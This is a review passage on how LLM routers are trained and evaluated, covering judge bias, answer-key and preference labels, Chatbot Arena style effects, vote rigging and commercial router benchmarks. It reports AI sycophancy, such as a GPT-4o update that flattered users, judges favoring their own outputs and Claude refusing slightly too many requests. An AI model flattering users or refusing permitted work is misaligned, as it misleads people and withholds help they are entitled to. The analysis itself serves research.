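Recent estimates differ on how large these biases are. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gathers rough figures from other work, listing "reported or expected" sizes of 5–15% for position bias, 10–20% for length bias and 10–25% for a preference for the judge's own model family. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias about ten times smaller than studies from around 2023 reported, although it used only one grading prompt and one way of varying length. It also found only a small position bias in the best judges.

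Accuracy varied much more. The same evaluation measured agreement on JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, with a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875, GPT-5.4 0.606 and the older GPT-4o only 0.309. Labeling the same answers with different judges could therefore produce quite different routers.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested LLM judges for 12 biases and found severe ones in most of them, including strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges handling both images and text were affected more by length than by answer order, and that they tended to favor their own outputs. Self-preference is a particular concern in routing because the judge is often one of the models the router chooses from.

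A judge can also give high scores to answers with obvious flaws. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that each contained one of 11 flaws, while raising their overall quality. A judge built on GPT-4o gave high scores to answers with each of the 11 flaws, including factual errors.

The examples in a judge's prompt can also change its verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad (2026) kept a set of answers to questions about videos fixed and varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the examples shown to the judge. When most examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose by about 30 percentage points on one benchmark and 20 on another. When most were rejections, there was no matching drop. Ahmad did not train a router, but labels from a prompt with mostly acceptances would make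 weak models look adequate more often than they are, and a router trained on those labels would probably send too few queries to stronger models.

### The "Unsolvability Ceiling" study

*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) examined judge-made router labels on a large scale. The "ceiling" in the title is the share of requests that at least one model in the pool can solve. If bad grading makes a request look unsolvable, the labels don't train a router to send it to a stronger, more expensive model.

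The study used four models from Google's Gemma 4 family: E2B, E4B, 26B-A4B and 31B, from smallest to largest. Each answered 51,689 requests, for a total of 206,756 answers. About 60% of the requests were general instructions from the Alpaca dataset or conversations from ShareGPT. The rest came from MMLU, the medical exam MedQA, and two programming tests. One of the four candidates, 26B-A4B, was also the judge. It scored each answer 0 if wrong or unhelpful, 1 if partly correct, and 2 if correct and complete. The label for a request was the smallest model that scored 2. For 17% of requests, no model scored 2.

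MMLU and MedQA have answer keys, so Garg and Sagtani could compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers.

| Model | MMLU: judge / key | MedQA: judge / key |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 42.4% / 53.2% | 38.1% / 42.9% |
| E4B | 47.3% / 62.1% | 50.8% / 59.0% |
| 26B-A4B | 54.5% / 77.0% | 84.4% / 78.4% |
| 31B | 58.3% / 82.1% | 88.8% / 83.3% |

On MMLU, the judge underrated every model, especially the larger ones. Moving from E2B to 31B gained 15.9 percentage points by the judge's scores and 28.9 by the answer key, so a router trained on the judge's scores would escalate too rarely. On MedQA, the judge overrated the two larger models, which wrote confident, well-organized medical prose even when they chose the wrong answer. The same move gained 50.7 points by the judge's scores and 40.4 by the answer key, so a router trained on the judge's scores would escalate too often.

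Cut-off answers caused some of the distortion. Answers were limited to 256 tokens on MMLU, where 65% hit the limit, and 512 on MedQA, where 57% did. The judge usually scored cut-off answers 0 or 1, even if the model had already found the right answer. A program also could not extract an answer letter from 12.4% of E2B's MMLU answers and 5.4% of 31B's.

The answer-key percentages leave out those unreadable answers, which inflates the small model's accuracy. If they count as wrong, E2B's accuracy on MMLU falls to about 47% and 31B's to about 78%. E2B's accuracy is then within about 4 points of its judge score, but 31B's is still about 19 points above its judge score. The judge therefore underrated the largest model, but so many answers were cut off that it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from the judge's scoring and how much from the token limit.

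Some of the "unsolvable" requests were unsolvable only for this pool of models. When Garg and Sagtani gave 1,155 of them to DeepSeek V3, a model from another family, it solved 46.7% of those from MMLU and 36.2% of those from MedQA.

### How a 79.3% majority took over the routers

Garg and Sagtani then trained three routers to predict the smallest adequate model, using 12,000 requests from Alpaca. The correct label was E2B for 79.3% of the requests, E4B for 10.0%, 26B-A4B for 6.5% and 31B for 4.2%. Two of the routers used simple features such as a request's length and punctuation. The third was DistilBERT, a small language model that takes the request's full text as input.

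The three routers predicted the right label for 79.27%, 79.30% and 79.40% of 3,000 test requests, while always answering "E2B" would have scored 79.3%. The two simple routers never correctly identified a request that needed a larger model. DistilBERT identified only 3.6% of the requests labeled 26B-A4B and none of those labeled with other larger models.

When one label is so common, a router needs strong evidence to predict any other. Before 31B becomes a better guess than E2B, the request must have features about 19 times as common among 31B requests as among E2B requests (79.3 / 4.2). Ordinary training also weights all errors equally, so sending a hard medical question to the smallest model counts the same in training as sending a greeting to the largest.

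The researchers ran two controls to test whether the routers had learned anything from the requests. They replaced the features with random numbers in one and shuffled the labels in the other, which broke any link between a request and the model it needed. Accuracy was 79.30% in both controls, so the real routers did only as well as routers that had nothing to learn.

They also trained a balanced classifier, which gives errors on rare labels more weight. Its accuracy fell to 41.6%, but it correctly identified 54.8% of the requests that needed 31B, along with 47.1% of those labeled E2B, 13.3% of those labeled E4B and 9.3% of those labeled 26B-A4B. Garg and Sagtani conclude that the task is learnable and that the training objective caused the collapse. The evidence for this is weak, since the four rates average 31% and random guessing would average 25%. Reweighting stopped the router from always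 choosing E2B, but the router still wasn't good at telling requests apart, probably because the features contained little useful information.

The collapse hurt performance most on medical questions. The collapsed router scored 78.7% on Alpaca but 39.2% on MedQA, close to the 38.1% that the judge gave E2B alone. When asked which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy should get, E2B answered "Rickets", the disease the supplement prevents, while both larger models answered correctly.

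The study doesn't show that judge bias caused the collapse, because the routers trained only on Alpaca and the distorted MMLU and MedQA scores never entered their labels. The 79.3% figure is also specific to Alpaca. Across all six datasets, E2B was the label for about 61% of the requests that some model solved. The paper's estimate that bad labels caused a loss of 13 to 17 percentage points comes mainly from the disagreement between the judge and the answer key, not from retraining a router on corrected labels.

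Imbalanced labels can also push a router toward the strong model. *HyDRA* (2026) routes programming requests, about two-thirds of which depend on files in the user's project. Its developers gave all of these the same default label, which favors stronger models. Most of the router's labels therefore reflect this cautious guess rather than any model's measured performance.

### What answer keys fix and what they leave out

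Labels based on an answer key don't depend on a judge's preferences. A wrong answer is marked wrong however confident the prose or similar the model is to the judge, and anyone can check the grading. A small number of these labels can be enough to improve a router. About 1,500 of them improved the performance of all four of Ong and colleagues' routers on MMLU.

Labels based on answer keys still depend partly on chance, because most router builders sample only one answer per model. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, rewrote each question in five ways and sampled five answers to each version from each of six models. The best model for a question changed between samples for 97% of questions on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and for 64.5% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500.

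To correct for this, the researchers average over the samples and score each model as

average quality − λ × average cost − β × standard deviation of quality.

The last term penalizes unreliable models. With β at 0.2, a model that is right half the time loses 0.10 and one that is right 90% of the time loses 0.06. These labels improved results in 40 of 42 comparisons, usually by one to three points. The gain is modest given how often the best model changed, perhaps because many changes were between about equally good models.

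A more serious limit is that most requests have no answer key. In Garg and Sagtani's data, neither Alpaca nor ShareGPT had one. A router trained only on exam questions has to extrapolate to cover letters, travel plans and personal advice, and its labels don't show whether an answer is clear, tactful or the right length. Some benchmarks cover emotions, but their keys can only check whether a model names the emotion in a line of dialogue, not whether it would respond kindly to someone who is upset.

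Grading with an answer key also checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess on a four-option question gets full credit and a sound solution with a slip in the last line gets none. A judge can give partial credit, as Garg and Sagtani's did with its score of 1, but this reintroduces the judge's biases. Garg and Sagtani recommend using both methods where a key exists, and building the labels from whichever better fits the router's purpose.

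### Two routers from 2026

Many current routers learn from large public tables of benchmark scores. *SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) uses one with 20 models and 11,481 questions from 15 datasets. A language model first answers 16 questions about each request, such as whether it needs mathematics, how many steps it takes and how precise the answer must be. A second model then predicts each candidate model's score from these answers, and training minimizes the squared error of the predictions.

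SeLMRoute averaged 72.1% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the best single model and 91.9% for an oracle. A much simpler router, given only the question's category (mathematics, code, logic, knowledge or emotion), reached 71.1%, so the category alone was enough for about two-thirds of the gain over the best single model. SeLMRoute's 16 questions still let an operator see what the router's choice was based on, but its target is benchmark accuracy.

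Lai and Ye (2026), in *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere*, trained a router called RouteFM on 1.73 million scores from four public collections. The router is not given the models' names. It predicts each candidate's quality and cost on a new request from a few past requests and the model's scores and costs on them. It then applies the usual rule of quality minus λ times cost. RouteFM is trained both to predict accurately and to keep regret low, where regret is the best available quality minus the expected quality of the router's choice. If two models score 0.9 and 0.6 and the router picks the better one with probability 0.7, its expected quality is 0.81 and its regret is 0.09.

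RouteFM's main advantage is that it needs little data about new models. On a benchmark of image and text questions that it had not trained on, it beat the best competing router by 2.2 points when given eight scored examples per model. With plentiful examples, its lead shrank to 0.07 points.

Hiding the names stops the router from favoring a model because of its brand, but it doesn't remove bias from the scores. If a judge overrates one model's long answers, RouteFM receives the inflated scores as evidence of what the model can do. An operator who adds a new model with only eight scored examples therefore needs to be especially careful about who or what scored them.

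## Where users' preferences and correct answers diverge

The model that users prefer is often also the more accurate one. When it isn't, a router trained on votes still picks the model users prefer. Suppose models A and B cost the same, and on one kind of request A is right 80% of the time and B 72%, but B gets 55% of the votes and A 45%. A router trained on votes picks B. Compared with a router that picks A, it wins 10 more votes out of every 100 and gives 8 more wrong answers.

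This can happen even if voters usually recognize the right answer. Suppose both models are right on 60 of every 100 requests, only A on 20, only B on 12 and neither on 8. When exactly one answer is right, voters pick it 70% of the time, which gives A about 18 votes from those 32 requests. On the other 68, the answers are both right or both wrong, so suppose voters choose by style and prefer B's 60% of the time. A gets about 27 of those votes, for a total of about 45 out of 100, even though it is right on 80 requests and B on 72.

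### Meta-Router's bias term

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Router*, turn this disagreement into a quantity that a router can learn. For a request q, m(q) is the strong model's average advantage over the weak one when experts or an answer key grade the answers. Its average advantage when people or a judge simply say which answer they prefer is η(q). The bias of the preferences is

Δ(q) = m(q) − η(q).

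With an answer key, a request counts as 1 if only the strong model answers correctly, −1 if only the weak model does, and 0 otherwise. A preference counts as 1 for the strong model, −1 for the weak model, and 0 for a tie. In the example, where A is the strong model, m is 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08, η is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, and Δ is 0.18.

The router should send a request q to the strong model when m(q) is greater than λ times that model's extra cost. A router trained on preferences compares η(q) with that threshold instead. As with a judge's bias, moving the threshold corrects the mismatch only if Δ is the same for every request.

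Estimating Δ(q) is difficult because each training request usually has only one kind of label. Medical researchers have the same problem when each patient receives either a drug or a placebo. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat expert grading as the drug and preference grading as the placebo. Δ(q) is then the effect on a request's label of switching from preference grading to expert grading, which statisticians call a conditional average treatment effect.

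One of their two estimators, the R-learner, first predicts two things from the request alone: the label it will have, γ(q), and the chance that it received expert grading, p(q). It then compares these predictions with the actual label o and the actual type of grading t, which is 1 for expert and 0 for preference. The estimate is the function Δ that minimizes

sum over all labels of [(o − γ(q)) − (t − p(q)) × Δ(q)]².

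Suppose experts graded half of the medication questions in the training data and gave the strong model an average advantage of 0.1, while preferences on the other half gave it 0.5. Then the predicted advantage γ is 0.3, and p is 0.5. For the expert labels, t − p is 0.5 and the average label is 0.2 below γ. For the preference labels, t − p is −0.5 and the average label is 0.2 above γ. Dividing either difference from γ by its t − p gives a Δ of −0.4.

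Meta-Router then adds the estimated Δ to every preference label, so a preference for the strong model on a medication question counts as 0.6 instead of 1. The final router trains on both the expert labels and the corrected preference labels. The second estimator, the DR-learner (for "doubly robust"), predicts the expert label and the preference label separately, then adjusts for its prediction errors. With enough data, it estimates Δ correctly if either those label predictions or the predicted chances of expert grading are accurate.

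Both estimators need the two sets of labels to cover similar requests. If experts graded only exam questions and people voted only on cover letters, the data could not be used to estimate how experts would have graded the letters. The two kinds of label also have different units, so Zhang and colleagues rescale the expert scores so that they vary as much as the preferences do. The size of Δ depends partly on that choice.

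### Tests on medical, legal and financial requests

The main experiment used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring rubrics that 262 physicians helped to write. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strong model and Gemma 3 12B the weak one. GPT-5-mini produced the "gold-standard" labels by scoring each answer against the physicians' rubric, and the preference labels by picking the better of the two answers without the rubric. The experiment therefore tests the correction of a model's preferences rather than people's. It also relies on GPT-5-mini to apply the rubrics correctly, a limitation that the researchers acknowledge.

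In the published version of the paper, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) report that the rescaled rubric labels averaged about 0.47 lower than the preference labels, which run from −1 to 1. GPT-5-mini therefore favored Gemini 2.5 Pro much more when it judged without the rubric. A router trained on those preferences would tend to escalate requests for which the rubric labels showed little benefit from escalating.

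The researchers set aside 500 requests for testing and gave each router 100, 500 or 1,000 gold-standard labels, with preference labels for all the rest. They repeated this with 200 random splits and measured how much each router improved the rubric score over random mixing at the same share of strong-model calls. Meta-Router did better than a router trained on preferences alone and one trained on an uncorrected mixture of both kinds of label, most clearly when gold-standard labels were scarce. The router trained on the uncorrected mixture gained little even with 1,000 gold-standard labels. The paper plots these gains but doesn't give the numbers.

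Subtracting the average bias from every preference label worked about as well as making no correction, which suggests that the bias differs considerably between requests. Without the rescaling, Meta-Router did not clearly beat a router trained only on the gold-standard labels, so the method needs careful setup to benefit from the preferences.

Another test used 676 law and finance questions from PRBench, with 50 to 150 gold-standard labels. The DR-learner consistently beat the simpler routers, while the R-learner had no clear advantage. In the 2025 version of the paper, the R-learner performed best on HealthBench in every setting, so an operator would have to test both.

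Meta-Router requires expert labels. Zhang and colleagues write that in subjects without them, no current method can align the router with what experts would want, because users' preferences contain no information about their own bias.

### What voters reward

Accuracy does influence votes. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much it counts from 115,396 Arena votes cast in 2024 and 2025. They had the language model GLM 5.2 score each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and a program recorded its length and formatting. Their formula for an answer's appeal to a user is roughly

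appeal = the model's general appeal + the user's tastes × the answer's style − the user's accuracy weight × the cost of its errors.

The difference in appeal between two answers determines the chance that the user prefers one to the other. The table shows the estimates for a user with average tastes when the answers differ in only one respect.

| First answer compared with the second | Chance that the user prefers the first |
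|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| Longer by one standard deviation | 60% |
| Accuracy score of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Contains a table | 54% |

Voters penalize bad errors heavily and small ones lightly. By these estimates, an answer with an accuracy score of 7 would beat a perfect one about 52% of the time if it were one standard deviation longer. When a router's pool contains only good models, their answers usually differ little in accuracy, so length can matter more. Accuracy also matters less on requests where the winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted.

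GLM 5.2 scored the answers' accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8, used as a second judge, put answers in the same accuracy band (low, middling or high) in 81% of cases, but the two often disagreed about middling answers. Some of the voters' apparent indifference to small errors may therefore be due to scoring mistakes.

Arena's researchers had found an effect of style two years earlier. In the summer of 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked near the top of the leaderboard, above Claude models that many experienced users thought better. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* put this down to GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks and to Claude's refusing slightly too many requests. That August Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry model:

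P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[ξ_A − ξ_B + β × (style of A − style of B)]).

Style here means length and the use of formatting such as headings and lists. Fitting the formula estimates the effect of style, β, together with the models' strength scores, ξ, which then measure each model's appeal apart from its style. Controlling for style changed the ranking. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) later added emotional tone and emoji to the controls. With these included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

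Liu (2026) predicted the winners of about 140,000 Arena comparisons from style features alone, with an AUC of 0.656, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Style therefore helps predict users' votes but leaves most of the outcome unexplained.

None of these analyses can fully separate style from quality. A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, and Chen and colleagues note that a positive tone may accompany better answers. A router trained on the style-adjusted scores might therefore lose some quality. Experiments with deliberately flawed answers avoid this problem. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji used a language model to write such answers and had crowd workers, experts and judges rate them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

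### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear, for example by accepting a mistaken premise in their question. People who don't notice the mistake may well prefer an answer that accepts it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on such preferences makes a model more sycophantic if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among those the reward model scores highly. It traces this overrepresentation to a particular bias in the people who compared the answers.

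OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It released the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

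The episode concerned the training of one model, not routing, but it is relevant to routers that learn from user approval. User ratings helped cause the fault, and OpenAI's trial of whether users liked the result failed to catch it. A router trained on votes and tested only on votes has the same weakness. ChatGPT's router also learns partly from what users prefer.

Researchers disagree about how much users' preferences contribute to sycophancy in models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes that preference data is the cause, and it also examines the data from the earlier stage of training in which models imitate example answers. For routing, the origin of a model's sycophancy matters less than whether users vote for sycophantic answers. A router can send people with mistaken premises to the model that agrees with them most, even though it can't make any model more agreeable.

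### Rigged votes

Some votes may not be honest preferences. A high place on the Arena leaderboard is valuable publicity, which gives companies a motive to cheat. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to avoid disturbing the real site.

An attacker who recognizes the favored model by its writing and votes for it whenever it appears will raise its rank only slowly. Arena had more than 190 models, so any one of them appeared in only about 1% of comparisons, and gaining a single place could take over 10,000 votes. Min and colleagues' attack uses every comparison. Because the Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together, a vote between two other models also shifts the favored model's position relative to its rivals. A classifier guesses which two models wrote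 the answers, and the attacker casts whichever vote most improves the favored model's score relative to the model one place above it.

With this attack, a few hundred votes were enough to improve a model's ranking. In one simulation, the attack raised the small model Phi-3-small-8k-Instruct by 15 places, compared with one place under ordinary voting.

The study measured rankings but did not train a router on the rigged votes. Where many models have similar scores, a model may gain several places from a score change too small to affect routing much. A router that learns separate scores for each kind of request is probably more vulnerable to rigged votes on rare subjects. SQL queries, for instance, are so rare on the Arena that an attacker who submitted nothing else could soon cast a noticeable share of the votes on them.

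### Routing by personal taste

A vote-trained router normally predicts what the average voter would like, but tastes differ. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 46% of users dislike emoji and 42% prefer an answer without a table, although the average user mildly likes both. They used their formula to calculate how much a router could gain from information about each user's tastes.

They collected answers from ten models to 4,916 Arena prompts and created simulated users by sampling preferences from the estimated distribution. They then used the formula to predict how often these users would prefer a router's choice to the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user. No real person voted on the routers' choices. The table shows the results on prompts and users held out for testing.

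| What the router knows | Picks among ten finished answers | Picks a model before any answer exists |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 53% | 50% |
| The user's tastes, learned from 40 past votes | not tested | 53% |
| The prompt and those learned tastes | 60% | 54% |
| The prompt and the user's exact tastes | 65% | 56% |

The 65% win rate in the paper's abstract is for a system that generates ten answers, is given the user's exact tastes and serves the answer that suits them best. This is much more expensive than ordinary routing, which generates only one answer. An ordinary router that had to learn the user's tastes from past votes won only 54% of the time, and one given only the prompt did no better than always using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

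Having ten answers to choose from accounts for much of the 65% win rate. With ten different answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of one from each of the ten models, a router given the user's tastes still won 61% of the time. A router given only the prompt did slightly better with the ten Gemini answers than with the ten models' answers.

Most of the gain from knowing the user seems to come from matching their taste rather than from more correct answers. The models the personalized router selected averaged 63 on an index of benchmark scores, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a related experiment, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to four instructions based on the user's style preferences, such as keeping answers short or leaving out emoji. The simulated users preferred the result 68% of the time. Nearly all of that improvement came from links, emoji, tables and length, and very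 little from accuracy. The formula also credits a link whether or not it works, so broken links could account for some of the predicted gain.

Style in this narrow sense explains only part of the divergence. When the simulated users differed only in their tastes for style, 27% of them had a different best model from the average user. When they differed only in how they valued broader traits of the models, such as whether a model reasons at length before answering, 47% did. Users may have good reasons for such preferences that neither the benchmarks nor the style measures capture.

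Other personalized routers also rely largely on simulated users. *PersonalizedRouter* (Dai, Feng and You, 2025) trained a router on records of which model suited each user. In one simulation, a language model given a written user profile chose the best answer, and in the other, a formula balanced performance against cost. The router beat the best alternative by 9.83% and 15.38% in these simulations, and by 6.05% on a small set of choices by real people. *Learning to Route LLMs from Implicit Cost-Performance Preferences via Meta-Learning* (2026) presents MetaRouter, which learns how each user weighs performance against cost and is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' method.

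Personalization makes the choice of label more important. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give no weight to accuracy. A less restricted version of their formula, in which 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers, fits the votes about equally well. A router that learns these tastes will stop protecting those users from errors, even if the tastes aren't real and the estimates only reflect mistakes by the accuracy judge.

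### Whether vote-trained routers pick worse models

No published study appears to have tested whether training a router on votes makes it choose more sycophantic models. A direct test would be to train the same router once on votes and once on answer keys, with the same pool and budget, and compare which models the two versions choose when a request contains a user's mistaken belief.

There is more evidence about accuracy, though it is indirect. Fradkin and colleagues' router for the average user selected models with a mean benchmark score of 68, and their personalized router selected models with a mean of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores measure the models' general performance, not the accuracy of the answers users would have received. Differences between models account for only 9% of the variation in judged accuracy, so a router that chooses among finished answers could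 pick accurate ones from lower-scoring models.

Zhang and colleagues' HealthBench experiment is closer to a direct test because it trained routers for the same two models on different labels and scored them all against the physicians' rubrics. The routers trained on preference labels performed worse, but those preferences came from GPT-5-mini, and people might have made different mistakes.

Exam results are more reassuring, since Frick and colleagues' router and Arena's Max roughly matched the best single models. The risk is larger when users can't check the answer and one model is much more pleasing than the others, but these studies hardly cover such requests.

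### The case for votes

The strongest reason to train on votes is that they cover what people actually ask. Fradkin and colleagues sorted 123,566 Arena prompts by topic and found that 19% were writing tasks and 16% asked for practical guidance, compared with 13% for coding and 6.7% for mathematics. For a wedding speech or a difficult email to a landlord, the user's opinion is a large part of quality, so a preference for a shorter or warmer answer is not a bias.

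Users also prefer accurate answers to some extent. When the judge gave two answers different accuracy scores, the more accurate one won 58% of the time. This rose to 64% when the two answers fell in different accuracy bands (low, middling or high). A router learns from many thousands of votes, so even this weak tendency can steer it toward accurate models where users' style preferences don't favor less accurate ones.

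An operator can keep this coverage and still check for bias. Zhang and colleagues recommend sampling requests from the router's real traffic, having experts grade the answers, and collecting cheap preferences on the rest. In their experiments, a few hundred expert-graded requests were enough for a measurable improvement. Experts and users might agree about the wedding speech, so the votes would need almost no correction, but the correction for a question about drug doses could be large enough to change which model answers.

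## The cost penalty and the behavior it rewards

Even a router with accurate labels can make choices that its users would object to. The usual rule is to pick the model with the highest predicted quality minus λ times cost. If the predictions are accurate, this rule gets the highest average quality for its budget, but an average counts every request equally. The router therefore spends money where an extra correct answer costs least, often on short or moderately hard requests, while the hardest ones go to the weak model.

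Wang and colleagues, at the company Fastino Labs, argue that this objective explains several habits of commercial routers.

### Six commercial routers against random mixing

The researchers collected 800 test questions, 100 from each of eight categories such as coding, mathematics and office work, and graded 26 models on them. In August 2026 they sent the same questions to six commercial routers in 14 settings. They recorded only each router's choice of model and generated the answers themselves, so that prices and grading were the same for every router.

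The baseline was random mixing between Gemini 3.7 Flash, the weak model, and Claude Opus 5. One setting, for a router from vLLM, came within the margin of error of this baseline, and the other 13 did clearly worse. The table shows one setting for each router. The last two columns give the router's accuracy minus that of random mixing at the same cost, in percentage points.

| Router | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy | Versus Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5 | Versus GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol |
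|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter auto (medium) | $43 | 76.1% | −5.5 | −3.9 |
| Azure (quality) | $52 | 79.3% | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| Not Diamond (quality) | $27 | 77.2% | −4.1 | −1.6 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | $69 | 80.9% | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Nadir (two tiers) | $120 | 81.1% | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| Orca (adaptive) | $29 | 71.0% | −10.5 | −8.0 |

The first pair is hard to beat because Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. Flash had also been out for less than two weeks, and some routers did not offer it yet. Wang and colleagues compared those routers with a mix of two slightly older models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. Compared with these matched baselines, five of the 14 settings were within the margin of error and the other nine still did worse.

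Some of the routers have a different target from the one in this test. OpenRouter's router picks the models its customers have used most for similar tasks in the past week, and vLLM's ignores cost. Their results show how well these routers save money, but are weak evidence of how a cost penalty affects a router.

Pool size also contributed to the poor results. Orca spread the questions over 96 models, most of which cost more than an equally accurate alternative. Even a router given each question's exact difficulty gained at most 1 point from having more than two models. A single ability score per model predicted most of the results, and adding subject-specific strengths improved the predictions only slightly. Larger pools may be more useful for a router optimized to win votes, because models differ in style as well as ability.

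### Why the hardest requests go to the weak model

Wang and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by the share of the 26 models that got it wrong. They then checked whether routers sent harder questions to more capable models, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The highest score for any router was 0.18, which means that when two questions differed in difficulty and went to models of different ability, the harder one went to the more capable model 59% of the time. The researchers call this weak correlation "difficulty blindness."

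They explain it with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty d, and sets the probability of a correct answer at σ(θ − d), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a question in place of the rival model. If the strong model has ability θ1 and the weak one θ2, escalating a question raises the chance of a correct answer by

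σ(θ1 − d) − σ(θ2 − d).

The table shows this gain for θ1 = 2 and θ2 = 0.

| Difficulty d | Strong model correct | Weak model correct | Gain from escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The gain is largest halfway between the two abilities, at d = (θ1 + θ2)/2. It shrinks toward zero on easier questions, which both models get right, and on harder ones, which both get wrong. Escalating a very hard question (d = 4) helps no more than escalating a very easy one (d = −2).

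If the strong model costs 1.8 cents more per question and λ is 0.1 for each cent spent, the gain from using the strong model has to exceed 0.18. The router then sends questions with difficulties between about −1.3 and 3.3 to the strong model. Easier and harder questions both go to the weak model, so a very hard question is handled the same way as a very easy one.

The same pattern appeared with real models. The weak model was gpt-oss-20b, a small model set to low reasoning effort, and the strong model was Opus 5. Escalating only the second-hardest fifth of the questions gave an accuracy 6.3 points higher than escalating only the hardest fifth. The difference was also significant on three of four other datasets. Part of it follows from how difficulty is defined, since a question that every model fails is counted among the hardest and can't benefit from escalation.

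The Rasch model shows what a good router would do under this rule, but it doesn't fully explain the commercial routers' behavior. For about three quarters of the test questions, fewer than half of the models answered incorrectly. Over most of that range of difficulty, a router that followed the rule well would still escalate harder questions more often. It would also beat random mixing, which none of the commercial routers did. Poor predictions therefore probably explain part of their insensitivity to difficulty.

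### Short answers and "accuracy hacking"

Providers charge by the token, so the strong model's extra cost grows with the length of the answer. On the illustrative price list from Elbakoury and colleagues, a million output tokens cost $30 from the top tier and $1.20 from the bottom tier. Excluding input costs, escalation adds about 0.6 cents to a 200-token answer and 11.5 cents to a 4,000-token one. With λ at 0.05 for each cent spent, escalation requires a gain of 3 percentage points for the short answer and 58 for the long one. The router would therefore escalate a trivia question with a short answer for a gain of 5 points, but not a programming task with a long answer for a gain of 40.

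Wang and colleagues use the term "accuracy hacking" for a router raising its accuracy by using the strong model where it is cheapest. In their tests with gpt-oss-20b and Opus 5, escalating the fifth of questions with the shortest answers to the strong model gave 59.5% accuracy at a cost of $1.03 per 1,000 questions. Random mixing between the same two models cost $20 to reach 59.3%. Escalating the hardest fifth gave 61.1% but cost nearly 70 times as much as escalating the fifth with the shortest answers.

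Questions with long answers also tended to be harder, with a correlation of 0.52, so a router that responded to difficulty would send more of them to expensive models. But in five of the 14 commercial settings, including one from Azure and one from Not Diamond, questions with longer answers went to significantly cheaper models. The researchers call this length reversal. They attribute it to some routers predicting the length of each answer and including it in the cost, as the published design CARROT does, but they could not see inside the commercial routers to check.

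If every correct answer has the same value, using the strong model for short ones is good budgeting. But a correct 4,000-token program probably saves its user more work than a correct trivia answer, and both usually add the same amount to the score. An operator could give longer tasks more weight in the quality label, but someone would have to decide how much more.

### Recognizing the source instead of the difficulty

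Router benchmarks usually combine questions from several existing tests, which gives routers another shortcut. Suppose half the questions are school arithmetic, where the weak model is right 95% of the time and the strong one 97%, and half are competition mathematics, where the figures are 50% and 80%. A router that only recognizes which test a question came from can send all the competition questions to the strong model and gain 30 points on them. It scores well even if it can't distinguish a hard competition problem from an easy one.

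Wang and colleagues found signs of this in most of the commercial routers. They measured how well a question's source predicted the chosen model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenRouter's settings scored between 0.49 and 0.60, and vLLM's router, which assigns one model to each category, scored 0.79. Among questions from the same source, most routers' choices were almost unrelated to difficulty.

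Source is also closely related to answer length, so routing by source can benefit from accuracy hacking. Assigning one model to each source beat random mixing at the two lowest budgets when the researchers charged each answer its actual cost, but the advantage disappeared when they charged each model's average cost instead.

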